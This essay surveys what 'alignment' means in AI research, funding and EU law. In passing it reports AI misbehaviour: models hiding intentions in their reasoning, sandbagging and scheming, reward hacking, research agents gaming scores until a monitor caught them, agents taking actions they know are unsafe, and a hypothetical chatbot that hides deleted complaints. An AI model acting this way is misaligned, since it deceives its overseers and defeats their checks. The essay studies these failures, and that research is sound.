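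Grietzer argues that the phrase "the alignment problem" does more damage than the word alone, because it implies that there is only one. He lists six problems that go by this name:

- preventing AI agents from taking over
- making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people
- making AI good at the tasks people specify
- protecting people's ability to run their own lives
- teaching AI what people value
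- getting good long-term outcomes for society

Anyone who calls one of these problems "the" alignment problem assumes that solving it will solve the others, or that the others matter less. For example, many machine learning researchers count making a model more reliable as alignment, while people who fear an AI takeover dismiss the same work as capability research. Grietzer wants each side to say how it thinks reliability affects the risk of takeover. They could then debate that factual question instead of who gets to define "alignment".

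### Can one kind of alignment set back another?

The essay drew on internal writings by Tushita Jha, who developed the argument further with Rory Svarc and Mateusz Bagiński in 2026. They reduced the list to three ideals and argued that pursuing one can set back another.

| Ideal | What is aligned | To what | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable future AI optimises for | Aims that do not lead to a takeover | An AI hides its aims until nobody can stop it |
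| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | A moral or social standard from outside | A feed maximises clicks, as designed, and divides its readers |
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions | A model describes a photograph wrongly |

Their main example is hallucination. People concerned with social harm want a chatbot to make fewer false statements, because these spread misinformation. But a model that makes fewer mistakes is more competent, and it may also have a more accurate picture of its own situation. If it has aims that its developers would reject, that picture could help it scheme against them or sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test). People concerned with takeover might therefore object to the improvement unless it came with specific countermeasures.

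The argument depends on how developers reduce hallucination. Giving a model a search tool lets it find out more about the world, including about the people testing it. Training it to say "I don't know" may teach it something about the limits of its own knowledge, but doesn't give it that access. The final step also assumes that the model already has bad aims. Jha and colleagues' example shows that a conflict is possible, but they offer no measurements. They list as open questions how often work on hallucination increases abilities useful for scheming, and whether situational awareness goes with sandbagging.

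They also point to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, which made things up more often than the earlier GPT-4.5. A developer who looked only at mathematics scores could have missed this. The example shows that a model can improve on one measure while getting worse on another, but not that the improvement caused the decline. Research on models that reason in writing before they answer fits their claim more closely. Training such a model to keep undesirable thoughts out of its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to behave badly. The developer then gets the output it wanted, but people watching for a takeover lose a warning sign.

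A single ideal of alignment could cover all three even if they sometimes conflict. Jha and colleagues call this implausible, arguing that no single ideal can unite them if an intervention advances one and sets back another. But running may strengthen a patient's heart and wear out a knee, and a doctor can still aim at the patient's health. The doctor needs a way to weigh the heart against the knee, and the word "alignment" provides no such weighting for the three ideals.

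They take more seriously the objection that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. They reply that this claim needs positive evidence, which they had not found in the literature. They also deny that the dispute is only about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must think it unlikely, which is a disagreement about facts.

### Conflicts that researchers have measured

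In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found a trade-off between truthfulness and refusing harmful requests. They identified a direction in a small Llama chatbot's internal activity that made it give more wrong answers, then pushed the activity in the opposite direction. They tested the modified model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on two sets of harmful requests.

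| Strength of the push | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Harmful requests that succeeded (AdvBench) | Harmful requests that succeeded (StrongReject) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Two published methods for making models more truthful had a similar side effect. Mahmoud and colleagues traced it to parts of the network that contribute to both false answers and refusals. When they protected the features involved in refusal during training, the model kept its guardrails. The original methods did create a conflict between truthfulness and refusal, but better engineering could reduce it.

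The pushed model may have become more willing to answer as well as more truthful. Mahmoud and colleagues illustrate a "truthful response" with official-looking crime rates for six groups. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, which suggests that the model invented them.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied methods that train a model to be consistent with itself. In one method, the model drafts an answer, revises it, and then learns to give the revised version straight away. Africa and Mani applied seven such methods to 108 models that they had trained to misbehave.

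The results varied with the type of misbehaviour. The best methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score it, in 80% of runs. They reduced "emergent misalignment", in which bad behaviour spreads after training on a narrow set of bad examples, in about three quarters of runs. But sycophancy usually got worse. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs made a model less likely to confirm a user's wrong answer to a sum.

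Africa and Mani suggest that self-agreement weakens unstable behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. If a model flatters its users however they phrase a question, there is no inconsistency for self-agreement to correct. Selection can also contribute to the effect, because if a model is more confident when it agrees with the user, picking its most confident answer out of three will favour flattery. But training on the model's own unselected answers produced much of the drop in reward hacking and emergent misalignment, so selection was not the main cause of those improvements.

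Both studies show that a model can improve on one measure of alignment while getting worse on another. Neither study tests for a conflict between making a model more useful or less harmful today and preventing a takeover later, which is the conflict that matters most to Jha and colleagues.

### Safetywashing

A broad word can also let researchers present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily this could happen by checking whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones.

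They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the single weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. This combination, which accounted for 71% of the variation, became each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Spearman's correlation. With no ties, the formula is

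1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8.

| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
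| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Fairness in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren, Basart and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability. A company could raise its score on these benchmarks by training a bigger model and then announce that the model was safer.

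Two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing can give different results because they use different formulas. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% confident is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always says 90%. Both have a calibration error of 0. The Brier score adds a penalty for uncertainty, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model looks better although it is no better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for the calibration error.

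A high correlation with ability does not prove that a benchmark measures only ability. The companies that build the most capable models may also put the most work into training them to behave well, which would also produce a high correlation. Ren, Basart and colleagues checked this partly by testing base models, where the correlation for MT-Bench was still 0.64.

The paper's attack on alignment research goes further than its data support. It defines alignment as how well a system follows its operators' goals, measures it by which answers people prefer, and finds that it tracks capability. It then concludes that "alignment theory" is a counterproductive guide to safety research. This argument suffers from the same ambiguity that the paper set out to expose. MT-Bench rates the quality of conversations, which has little bearing on whether a capable system would resist correction, a central worry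 of alignment theory. The result therefore counts against the preference tests but does little to weaken the theory.

#### What later audits found

The models in that study are now old, and newer work studies agents, which use tools and carry out tasks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on two knowledge tests also tended to do better at ordinary customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). But they tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44), and their knowledge scores had almost no relation to how well they resisted jailbreaks (0.08). When the team added newer models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34, with wide margins of error. On these tests, more capable models are not reliably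 safer or less safe.

The benchmarks also ranked the same models differently. A small Llama model came first out of 18 on AgentHarm, which tests whether models complete harmful tasks, but last at recognising that a harmless record was harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can get credit for tasks it tried but was unable to complete. On R-Judge, another benchmark, a program that answered "unsafe" to every question would have beaten five of 21 models on the main score.

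*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examines 40 such benchmarks and notes that, in the reported results of several, agents recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway. Ren and colleagues had already found, when they tested models for lying, that a model can know what is right and not do it.

The complaint in 2024 was that many safety scores actually measured capability. The newer audits show that a safety score may have little to do with capability and still be a poor guide to a model's overall safety.

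### How far can ten measures stand in for alignment?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) makes the most ambitious use of such measures so far. Teams of five AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on small open models and sharing the results. Each team worked on one of ten failures, which together touch all three of Jha and colleagues' ideals. Power seeking and deception relate to takeover, social bias and privacy violations relate to social harm, and hallucination relates to reliability.

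The agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark:

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half of the gap to 1.0, and a rise from 0.50 to 0.54 closes 0.08 of it. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which here is √(0.5 × 0.08) = 0.2, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.29. Uneven progress lowers the geometric mean, and a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved.

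For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For the seven failures on which 28 experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not consider this a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

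The experiment avoids the simplest kind of safetywashing. It compares each model with itself before and after about half an hour of training, so a better score can't come from switching to a bigger model. It also provides some of the evidence for harmony that Jha and colleagues asked for. In further runs on two larger models, the agents reduced all ten failures together, so at least on these measures, improving one kind of alignment did not require making another worse.

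How much this shows about alignment as a whole depends on what the measures leave out. In one experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner made the agents look for more original methods. The new method for sycophancy did at least as well on the benchmarks but worse in Petri, an audit in which an AI holds longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. They also found that improving a single benchmark did not produce a general improvement, so the variety of tests mattered.

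The agents also sometimes gamed the measures, and a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the methods the paper reports came from this cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In a final experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, devised training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on the Petri audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. Because the audit was both the target and the test, the comparison is weaker evidence about behaviour the audit misses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that the result does not apply directly to overall alignment.

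They also name failures their method cannot address. Nobody can improve a score for a problem nobody has noticed, and some problems may appear only when an agent works for days. Most existing tests share this limit. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks their designers had specified in advance, while only two benchmarks looked for wholly unforeseen risks.

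An AI takeover would be rare, possibly without precedent, and the system responsible would have reason to behave well when tested. Lower scores for deception and power seeking in small models are some evidence that training can influence these tendencies, but only weak evidence that it would do so in a system able to recognise the test.

### Talking past each other

Ngo thinks the problem extends beyond the word "alignment". In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), he describes two communities with different basic concepts. In classic machine learning, a designer gave an agent a goal by writing a reward function, a formula that scores the agent's behavior. Safety researchers talked about giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language, which made little sense in terms of reward functions. They also discussed situational awareness and systems whose goals differ from the ones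 their training rewarded.

Language models then arrived, and people did give them instructions in ordinary language. Ngo considers this a victory for the safety researchers' concepts. In his view, machine learning researchers adopted the new terms without working out how they fit with the old ones, and most could not clearly explain why a model follows instructions.

Ngo regrets how much effort safety researchers, himself included, spent translating their ideas into machine learning terms. To make one of their worries acceptable, some of them described it as "goal misgeneralization", in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but carries over wrongly to new situations. Ngo objects that the term implies there is a correct way to carry a goal over, when the original problem was the lack of any clear standard. He grants that machine learning researchers pushed their colleagues to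 be more precise and to know the existing literature, and that putting one idea, "out-of-context reasoning", in machine learning terms may have led to good experiments.

Commenters challenged parts of this. One thought that Ngo's division of the field into camps would make it more polarised. The same commenter argued that researchers can do useful work on scheming before they settle what "alignment" means, because a rough working concept is enough to start experiments.

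In his other essay, Ngo makes the more serious charge that "alignment research" and "capabilities research" are no longer meaningfully different. OpenAI researchers worked on RLHF as safety research, and it became part of ChatGPT, whose success brought billions of dollars into AI development. Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this because contractors had preferred a small InstructGPT model to a far larger one trained without RLHF.

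Even if Ngo is right about the history, it is unclear how much the word "alignment" contributed. He mainly blames a style of reasoning that let almost any advance count as safety work if somebody could describe a future where it helped. Some researchers argued, for instance, that faster progress now would prevent a more dangerous jump later. He also blames a reluctance to criticise powerful people. A vague word makes both habits easier, but companies also had commercial reasons to do the work. Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

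### Would another name help?

In *HCC Is All You Need*, Gilbert (2024) writes, "Perhaps we don't need the word 'alignment' at all." He argues in about a page that what academics call alignment is part of human-centered computing (HCC), a field that has spent more than 40 years fitting technology to people. Researchers in the field already ask who the users are, how anyone can know what they want, and whether they will still want it later.

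Treating alignment as part of human-centered computing works well for social judiciousness and for much of task reliability, and it could save researchers from rediscovering old results. But Gilbert sets aside the people who worry about superhuman AI and addresses only what he considers the sensible kind of alignment. Human-centered computing developed around tools that do not try to deceive the people who study them, so if it absorbed alignment, takeover avoidance would not belong to any field.

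Other proposals keep the subject and change the label.

| Proposal | What it would make clear | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified terms, such as "intent alignment" or "preference alignment" | Which target the researcher has in mind | People can define the qualified term differently too |
| "Aimability" and "goalcraft" | Whether the task is to steer an AI or to choose its goals | The two tasks may not separate cleanly |
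| "AI existential safety" | That the concern is human survival or humanity's long-term future | It leaves out lesser harms, and sounds strange to many people |
| Separate conference areas and reviewers | Which experts should judge a paper | It could harden today's divisions |

"Aimability" means getting an AI to do what its maker or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" means working out which goals would be good. The person who proposed the terms had run Twitter polls in which respondents split about evenly over which of the two "alignment" meant. Grietzer gives a reason to doubt that the two problems can be handled separately. Some goals may be easy to give an AI with one training method and almost impossible with another. If so, engineers can't perfect aimability first and leave the choice of goals to somebody else.

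Blunt names also have drawbacks. Some forum users like "AI-not-kill-everyone-ism", a deliberately clumsy name that no company could use for work on making a chatbot more polite. Another commenter replied that journalists read these forums and would take the danger less seriously under such a name.

Adding a qualifier to "alignment" is the only remedy in wide use. Researchers now write of intent, representational, sociotechnical and honesty alignment, with mixed results, since "honesty alignment" soon had two definitions. "Aimability" is used a little outside the forums. Ren, Basart and colleagues mention it, but in a list of arguments they consider dubious. Some people who already share the concern use "AI existential safety". Separate reviewers are another possible remedy, but ICLR's 2026 submission form still put alignment in one area with fairness, safety and privacy.

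No new name has replaced "alignment", even among its critics. Researchers can still write clearly without one if they state what they measured. Chen, Wen and Kirchner use "alignment failure" broadly, but they list the exact behaviour that each of their ten tests penalises. By "hallucination", for instance, they mean making claims that a given source does not support.

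## Has the word affected what gets funded?

Funders have to decide which proposals qualify, so they often draw boundaries that researchers leave vague. OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) have all paid for research on making AI safe. They differ in whether they call this research alignment and in what they exclude.

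### What the calls pay for

In 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, offered $10 million for research on the safety of superhuman AI. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* distinguishes aligning current systems from aligning future ones, but doesn't define alignment. OpenAI wrote that it aligned its current systems with RLHF "to ensure they are safe". It warned that RLHF might fail once models produced work that people could no longer judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. The money was for other approaches, including interpretability and using AI to help people check the work of other AI systems.

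OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million and did not list any excluded subjects. It welcomed applicants who had never worked on alignment. Fewer than 2% of applications succeeded, according to *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), the University of Oxford's announcement of an award to its engineering department.

Open Philanthropy distinguished more sharply between misalignment and ordinary mistakes. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it planned to spend about $40 million on 21 areas of technical research because it was concerned that misaligned systems might "pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people in the process". For research on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, the accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP*, required applicants to study cases where a model competently pursues a bad goal, not cases where it "merely" hallucinates,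 misunderstands or makes a mistake. Open Philanthropy expected such mistakes to become rarer as developers made models more capable.

A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a bridge would therefore be out of scope, while one that hides a fact from its operator to finish a task might qualify. Open Philanthropy applied the rule strictly only in that area, though it preferred proposals that followed the rule in some others. It also set a high bar for new approaches to aligning superintelligence and for conceptual work on AI risk, which are close to MIRI's original agenda. It said its priorities leaned towards areas its evaluators knew well.

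Open Philanthropy used the word more broadly in an earlier round, when it gave $15.7 million to 23 recipients for work on deep learning that could help with "AI alignment". Seven worked on better ways to use human feedback and eight on "truthful and honest AI". So about two thirds of the recipients worked on subjects that chatbot developers also care about, although Open Philanthropy listed the grants under risks from advanced AI.

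The UK AI Security Institute defines alignment broadly but funds a narrower range of work. Its 2025 call, *The Alignment Project*, defines alignment as "developing AI systems that operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". On its own, this definition would cover almost any fault in an AI product, but the institute's *Our priority research areas* limits the fund to two challenges: preventing AI systems from endangering "our collective security" even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try to.

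In the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), officials told applicants that projects on privacy, hardware security or image-recognition models could qualify if they were linked to AI safety. Policy research could also qualify if it fitted the fund's priorities. The officials ruled out some costs, such as lobbying and staff training, but did not rule out any whole subject. The institute also counts some post-training as alignment research. Its *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* describes such methods as "crucial tools for alignment" and includes consistency training, which Africa and Mani, at the same institute, found often made sycophancy worse.

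The fund began with £15 million in July 2025 and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and paid for 60 projects. The institute planned a second round for summer 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

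NSF funded related research under the name "safety". NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) asks for systems that cope with extreme events and ways to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. It says that safety "requires more than improving accuracy", so a proposal that only made a model more accurate would not be enough. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards, which ExecutiveGov reports went to 11 projects. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the programme, which NSF has since archived.

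### Where the largest sums go

These programmes are small beside what Coefficient Giving now spends. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest whose figures are often estimates, puts the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, at about $60 million in 2025.

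Coefficient Giving's spending totals cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", not just alignment. Fieldbuilding includes training people and starting organisations. One recent award gave Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, $68 million over three years. Another gave Redwood Research, known partly for its work on controlling AI that may be hostile, more than $70 million over two years. *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for people to found new organisations, covers "AI safety initiatives" and does not define alignment.

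Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant does explicitly fund alignment. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. The full grant is more than four times the size of the UK fund. Several of Resolution's founders came from the UK institute's Alignment Team, including its leader, Geoffrey Irving, who had been the institute's chief scientist.

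Resolution describes RLHF as today's main alignment technique, but its own goal is different. It is looking for reasons, preferably backed by theory, to expect that a model that behaves well in training and tests will also behave well in long tasks that nobody can fully supervise. One aim is to prove, under stated assumptions, that a training method makes unsafe behaviour rare enough given sufficient time and data. Resolution does not expect to prove this for real neural networks.

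### What the funded projects align

The definitions are broad, so it helps to ask what each project aligns and to what. Three of the UK institute's examples show the range of answers.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building "Scientist AI". One part of the system proposes hypotheses, and another part, trained to act on its own as little as possible, checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how an AI adapts to its users and what rules should govern it once it is in use. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, want to make the results of training easier to predict.

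Canadian partners in the fund are supporting two projects at the research institute Amii (2026) with $165,000 each for the first year. In one, Bei Jiang is looking for ways to measure errors so rare that ordinary tests miss them. In Germany, the ELLIS Institute (2026) is studying whether models can detect when someone is testing them.

| Project | What is aligned | To what | Sense it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
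| Scientist AI | A model's judgments about the world | Reliable evidence | Factuality, as a means of takeover avoidance |
| Rules and incentives | An AI's behaviour as it adapts | Users' preferences and the rules of its deployment | Intent alignment and social judiciousness |
| Predictable training | The model that training produces | The result its developers expected | Task reliability, and perhaps takeover avoidance |
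| Rare errors | A language model's output in unusual cases | What its developers count as correct | Task reliability |
| Test awareness | Behaviour when a model thinks nobody is testing it | Its behaviour under test | Takeover avoidance |
| NSF project on learning from specifications | A machine's learned behaviour | A written specification | Task reliability, under the name of safety |

Only the project on test awareness directly addresses the risk that an AI might deceive its overseers. Scientist AI ultimately has the same purpose, but it relies on better knowledge. Jha and colleagues feared that such knowledge could help a scheming model. LawZero's answer is to build a system with as few goals of its own as possible.

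Jiang's project shows how much the choice of funder can matter. A rare error may be an ordinary mistake. Open Philanthropy's rule on competent misbehaviour would exclude work on such mistakes, but the UK fund's wider terms allow it. Silverstein and Ganguli will also test whether a change to the network speeds up training and improves performance. The change could make models more capable whether or not it makes them easier to steer.

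### Who supports the published work

The conference tracker, which counted safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, also searched about 2,300 of them for links to any of a list of safety organisations and funders. About 600 had at least one. Among philanthropic funders, researchers credited Open Philanthropy most often, in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight.

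The share of linked papers fell by about half, from 33% for 2019 to 2025 (about 450 of 1,350) to 16% in 2026 (150 of 954). The share in 2019 alone was 56% (5 of 9), but nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, since two fewer links would have lowered it to a third.

The project's creators estimate that they missed around 10% of the links to organisations, because they searched only for names on their list and read only the first page and the start of the acknowledgments. Adding those would raise the 2026 figure to about 167 papers, or 17.5%. The 2026 data is also incomplete, with no NeurIPS papers yet. Neither gap is large enough to reverse the trend. Organisations dedicated to safety are publishing more each year, but most of the growth in safety papers comes from people outside them.

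### Inside the companies

Few company teams have "alignment" in their names, and those names don't reliably show what the teams do. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which ran the 2023 grants, lasted less than a year. The company later set up a Mission Alignment team to explain its mission to staff and the public, and broke it up in early 2026. That team's name used "alignment" in a sense closer to the one managers use. Anthropic's Alignment Science team studies problems such as models that only pretend to accept their training. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team works on overseeing AI and understanding what happens inside it.

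Most people who do what Xiao and Zhu's textbook calls alignment are on post-training teams. An annual review of technical safety research estimated in 2025 that more than 500 full-time staff across the industry were, "in some sense", doing what it called iterative alignment, or adjusting models by optimising their output. Many would do much the same work at a company with no interest in superintelligence, because customers want models that follow instructions.

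Spending on alignment is hard to compare when companies use the word differently. Suppose two companies each spend $200 million on post-training and $20 million on detecting hidden aims in models. If the first counts both as alignment and the second counts only the research on hidden aims, the first will appear to spend eleven times as much, $220 million compared with $20 million. A company could also raise its figure by moving the cost of contractors who compare chatbot answers from the product budget to the alignment budget.

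A common definition would not completely solve the problem, because one training run can teach a model to write clear summaries, refuse dangerous requests and admit ignorance. Accountants would have to decide how much of the run's cost to assign to each.

Counts of published papers can't replace budget figures. The tracker lists 107 safety papers with authors from Google DeepMind, 74 with authors from OpenAI and 51 with authors from Anthropic. The counts depend on how much each company publishes at three conferences, and a joint paper counts in full even if only one of its ten authors is from the company.

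### Has money gone astray?

People who complain that the word has distorted funding may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence: that funders describe their spending misleadingly, that they funded different work because of the word, or that safety research got less money than it otherwise would have.

Some public descriptions of alignment work have been loose. OpenAI's statement that it used RLHF to "ensure" its systems were safe went well beyond what Ouyang and colleagues had found, since InstructGPT would follow harmful instructions. When the British government announced the larger Alignment Project in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), it described research to ensure that AI systems "work as they're supposed to", which covers far more than the two challenges that applicants had to address. But applicants could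 read the actual scope, so these descriptions are more likely to have misled the public than the researchers. Nobody seems to have compared a large sample of grants with what their funders said about them, so the evidence is anecdotal.

It is harder to show that the word changed what funders paid for, because that requires knowing what they would have chosen without it. Here too the evidence is anecdotal. Ngo recalls researchers joining WebGPT because a colleague presented it as alignment work, but that concerns staff time at one company. Open Philanthropy's earlier round included many projects on human feedback and honesty, though it may have chosen them for their relevance to advanced AI, whatever they were called. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for NSF's programme, which didn't rely on the word.

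The tracker's figures are slight evidence against a large effect from safety funders. If their money had drawn most of the new researchers into the field, most of the new papers would probably name these funders, but 804 of the 954 papers in 2026 had no link to them recorded in the tracker. Companies, universities and government agencies outside the tracker's list may still have funded some of that work because it was labelled "alignment".

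There is no direct evidence that safety research lost money. Coefficient Giving's commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026 if it meets its forecast. They might have grown faster with a clearer word, but the organisation says that a shortage of staff time is holding it back and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Vague applications could add to the shortage by taking longer to assess, though no funder has published figures on this.

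A loss of funding is more plausible inside companies. If a company can get credit for safety by reporting ordinary product work as alignment, which would be a form of safetywashing, it has less reason to pay for research that its customers will never notice. Resolution argues that company safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Its founders blame the pull of urgent work for this, not the word "alignment". They know the field well, but they also have an interest in the argument because they compete with companies for researchers.

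## What do lawmakers, journalists and the public take it to mean?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses "alignment" in at least two senses and defines neither. One appears in *Recital 110*, which lists risks that general-purpose AI models could pose to society as a whole. A recital explains a law's purpose but imposes no duties of its own. The list includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and, as separate items, cyberattacks, help with making weapons, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation.

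Alignment in the recital is therefore a matter of control. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a bridge departs from its developer's intent, but few people would say the developer had lost control of it. The recital doesn't specify whether the intent that counts is that of the developer, the business that uses the model or the person typing the request.

The other sense is in *Annex XI*, which lists the technical documents that companies must prepare. For models that pose systemic risks, these include, where applicable, a description of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Here alignment is something a developer does to a model after pretraining, as in Xiao and Zhu's textbook. A company could truthfully describe how it taught its chatbot to be concise, and a regulator would learn nothing about control from that description. The regulator would have other evidence,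 because the annex also requires evaluation results and an account of the evaluations' limits.

Some readers of the Act use "alignment" much more broadly than the Act does. *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (2024) applies ideas from alignment research to the law itself, and counts inefficiency, privacy violations and catastrophe among the possible results of misalignment. But in the recital, alignment is one item on a list, and privacy falls under a different item.

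### Two audits that need different methods

Jha and colleagues complain that the Act's discussion of auditing doesn't distinguish between the ideals that share the name "alignment". Policymakers who require an "alignment audit" therefore have no principled way to choose a method. Jha and colleagues give two examples of such an audit, one for demographic bias and one for a model's ability to copy itself without help.

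An auditor can measure bias by comparing averages. Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications. The auditor submits 1,000 applications under names common in one ethnic group and 1,000 equivalent ones under names common in another. If the model shortlists 30% of one set and 25% of the other, the gap is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.039

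or 4 points. The gap is probably not due to chance, and the auditor needed only the model's ordinary answers to find it.

For self-replication, a single success matters more than the average. The auditor might put the model on an isolated computer, give it access to its own files and a second machine, and ask it to get a copy running there. If it fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would fail every time in

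0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or 5% of such tests. The failures may also mean that the auditor gave the model poor tools, or that the model was sandbagging. Neither audit can stand in for the other. Jha and colleagues worry that officials will order the wrong one, such as a test of self-replication when their real concern is discrimination.

The recital is a weaker example of this confusion than Jha and colleagues suggest, because it lists bias and self-replication as separate items. Their complaint applies better to anyone who orders or advertises an "alignment audit" without saying what it covers.

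A voluntary code that the EU published in 2025 to help companies comply with the Act draws finer distinctions. It treats misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as separate tendencies, and gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of the second. It lists hallucination, discriminatory bias and unreliability separately. The code also names misalignment, deception and self-replication as possible causes of losing control of a model. Its glossary defines "deception" but not "alignment" or "misalignment".

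### Definitions written for governments

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, much as Christiano did. But the entry adds that the intentions and values may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context.

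*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that "alignment" has many definitions, some of them incompatible. A common one requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to match what its creators or operators intend. The document reports that much research uses the narrower working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Chen and colleagues had a similar reason for leaving intentions out of their test for Codex.

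The wording matters. Suppose one debt-collection company tells its chatbot to frighten people into paying money they don't owe, and the chatbot obeys. Another asks its chatbot to collect only genuine debts, but the chatbot deletes complaints to meet its target and hides the deletions from the company.

| Text | The chatbot that frightens people | The chatbot that deletes complaints |
|---|---|---|
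| Recital 110 | Aligned, if the company's intent is the one that counts | Misaligned |
| The EU's voluntary code | Aligned with intent, misaligned with values | Misaligned with intent |
| Bengio and colleagues | Aligned with the company, misaligned with society's norms | Misaligned with the company |
| Working definition in the Singapore Consensus | Aligned | Misaligned |

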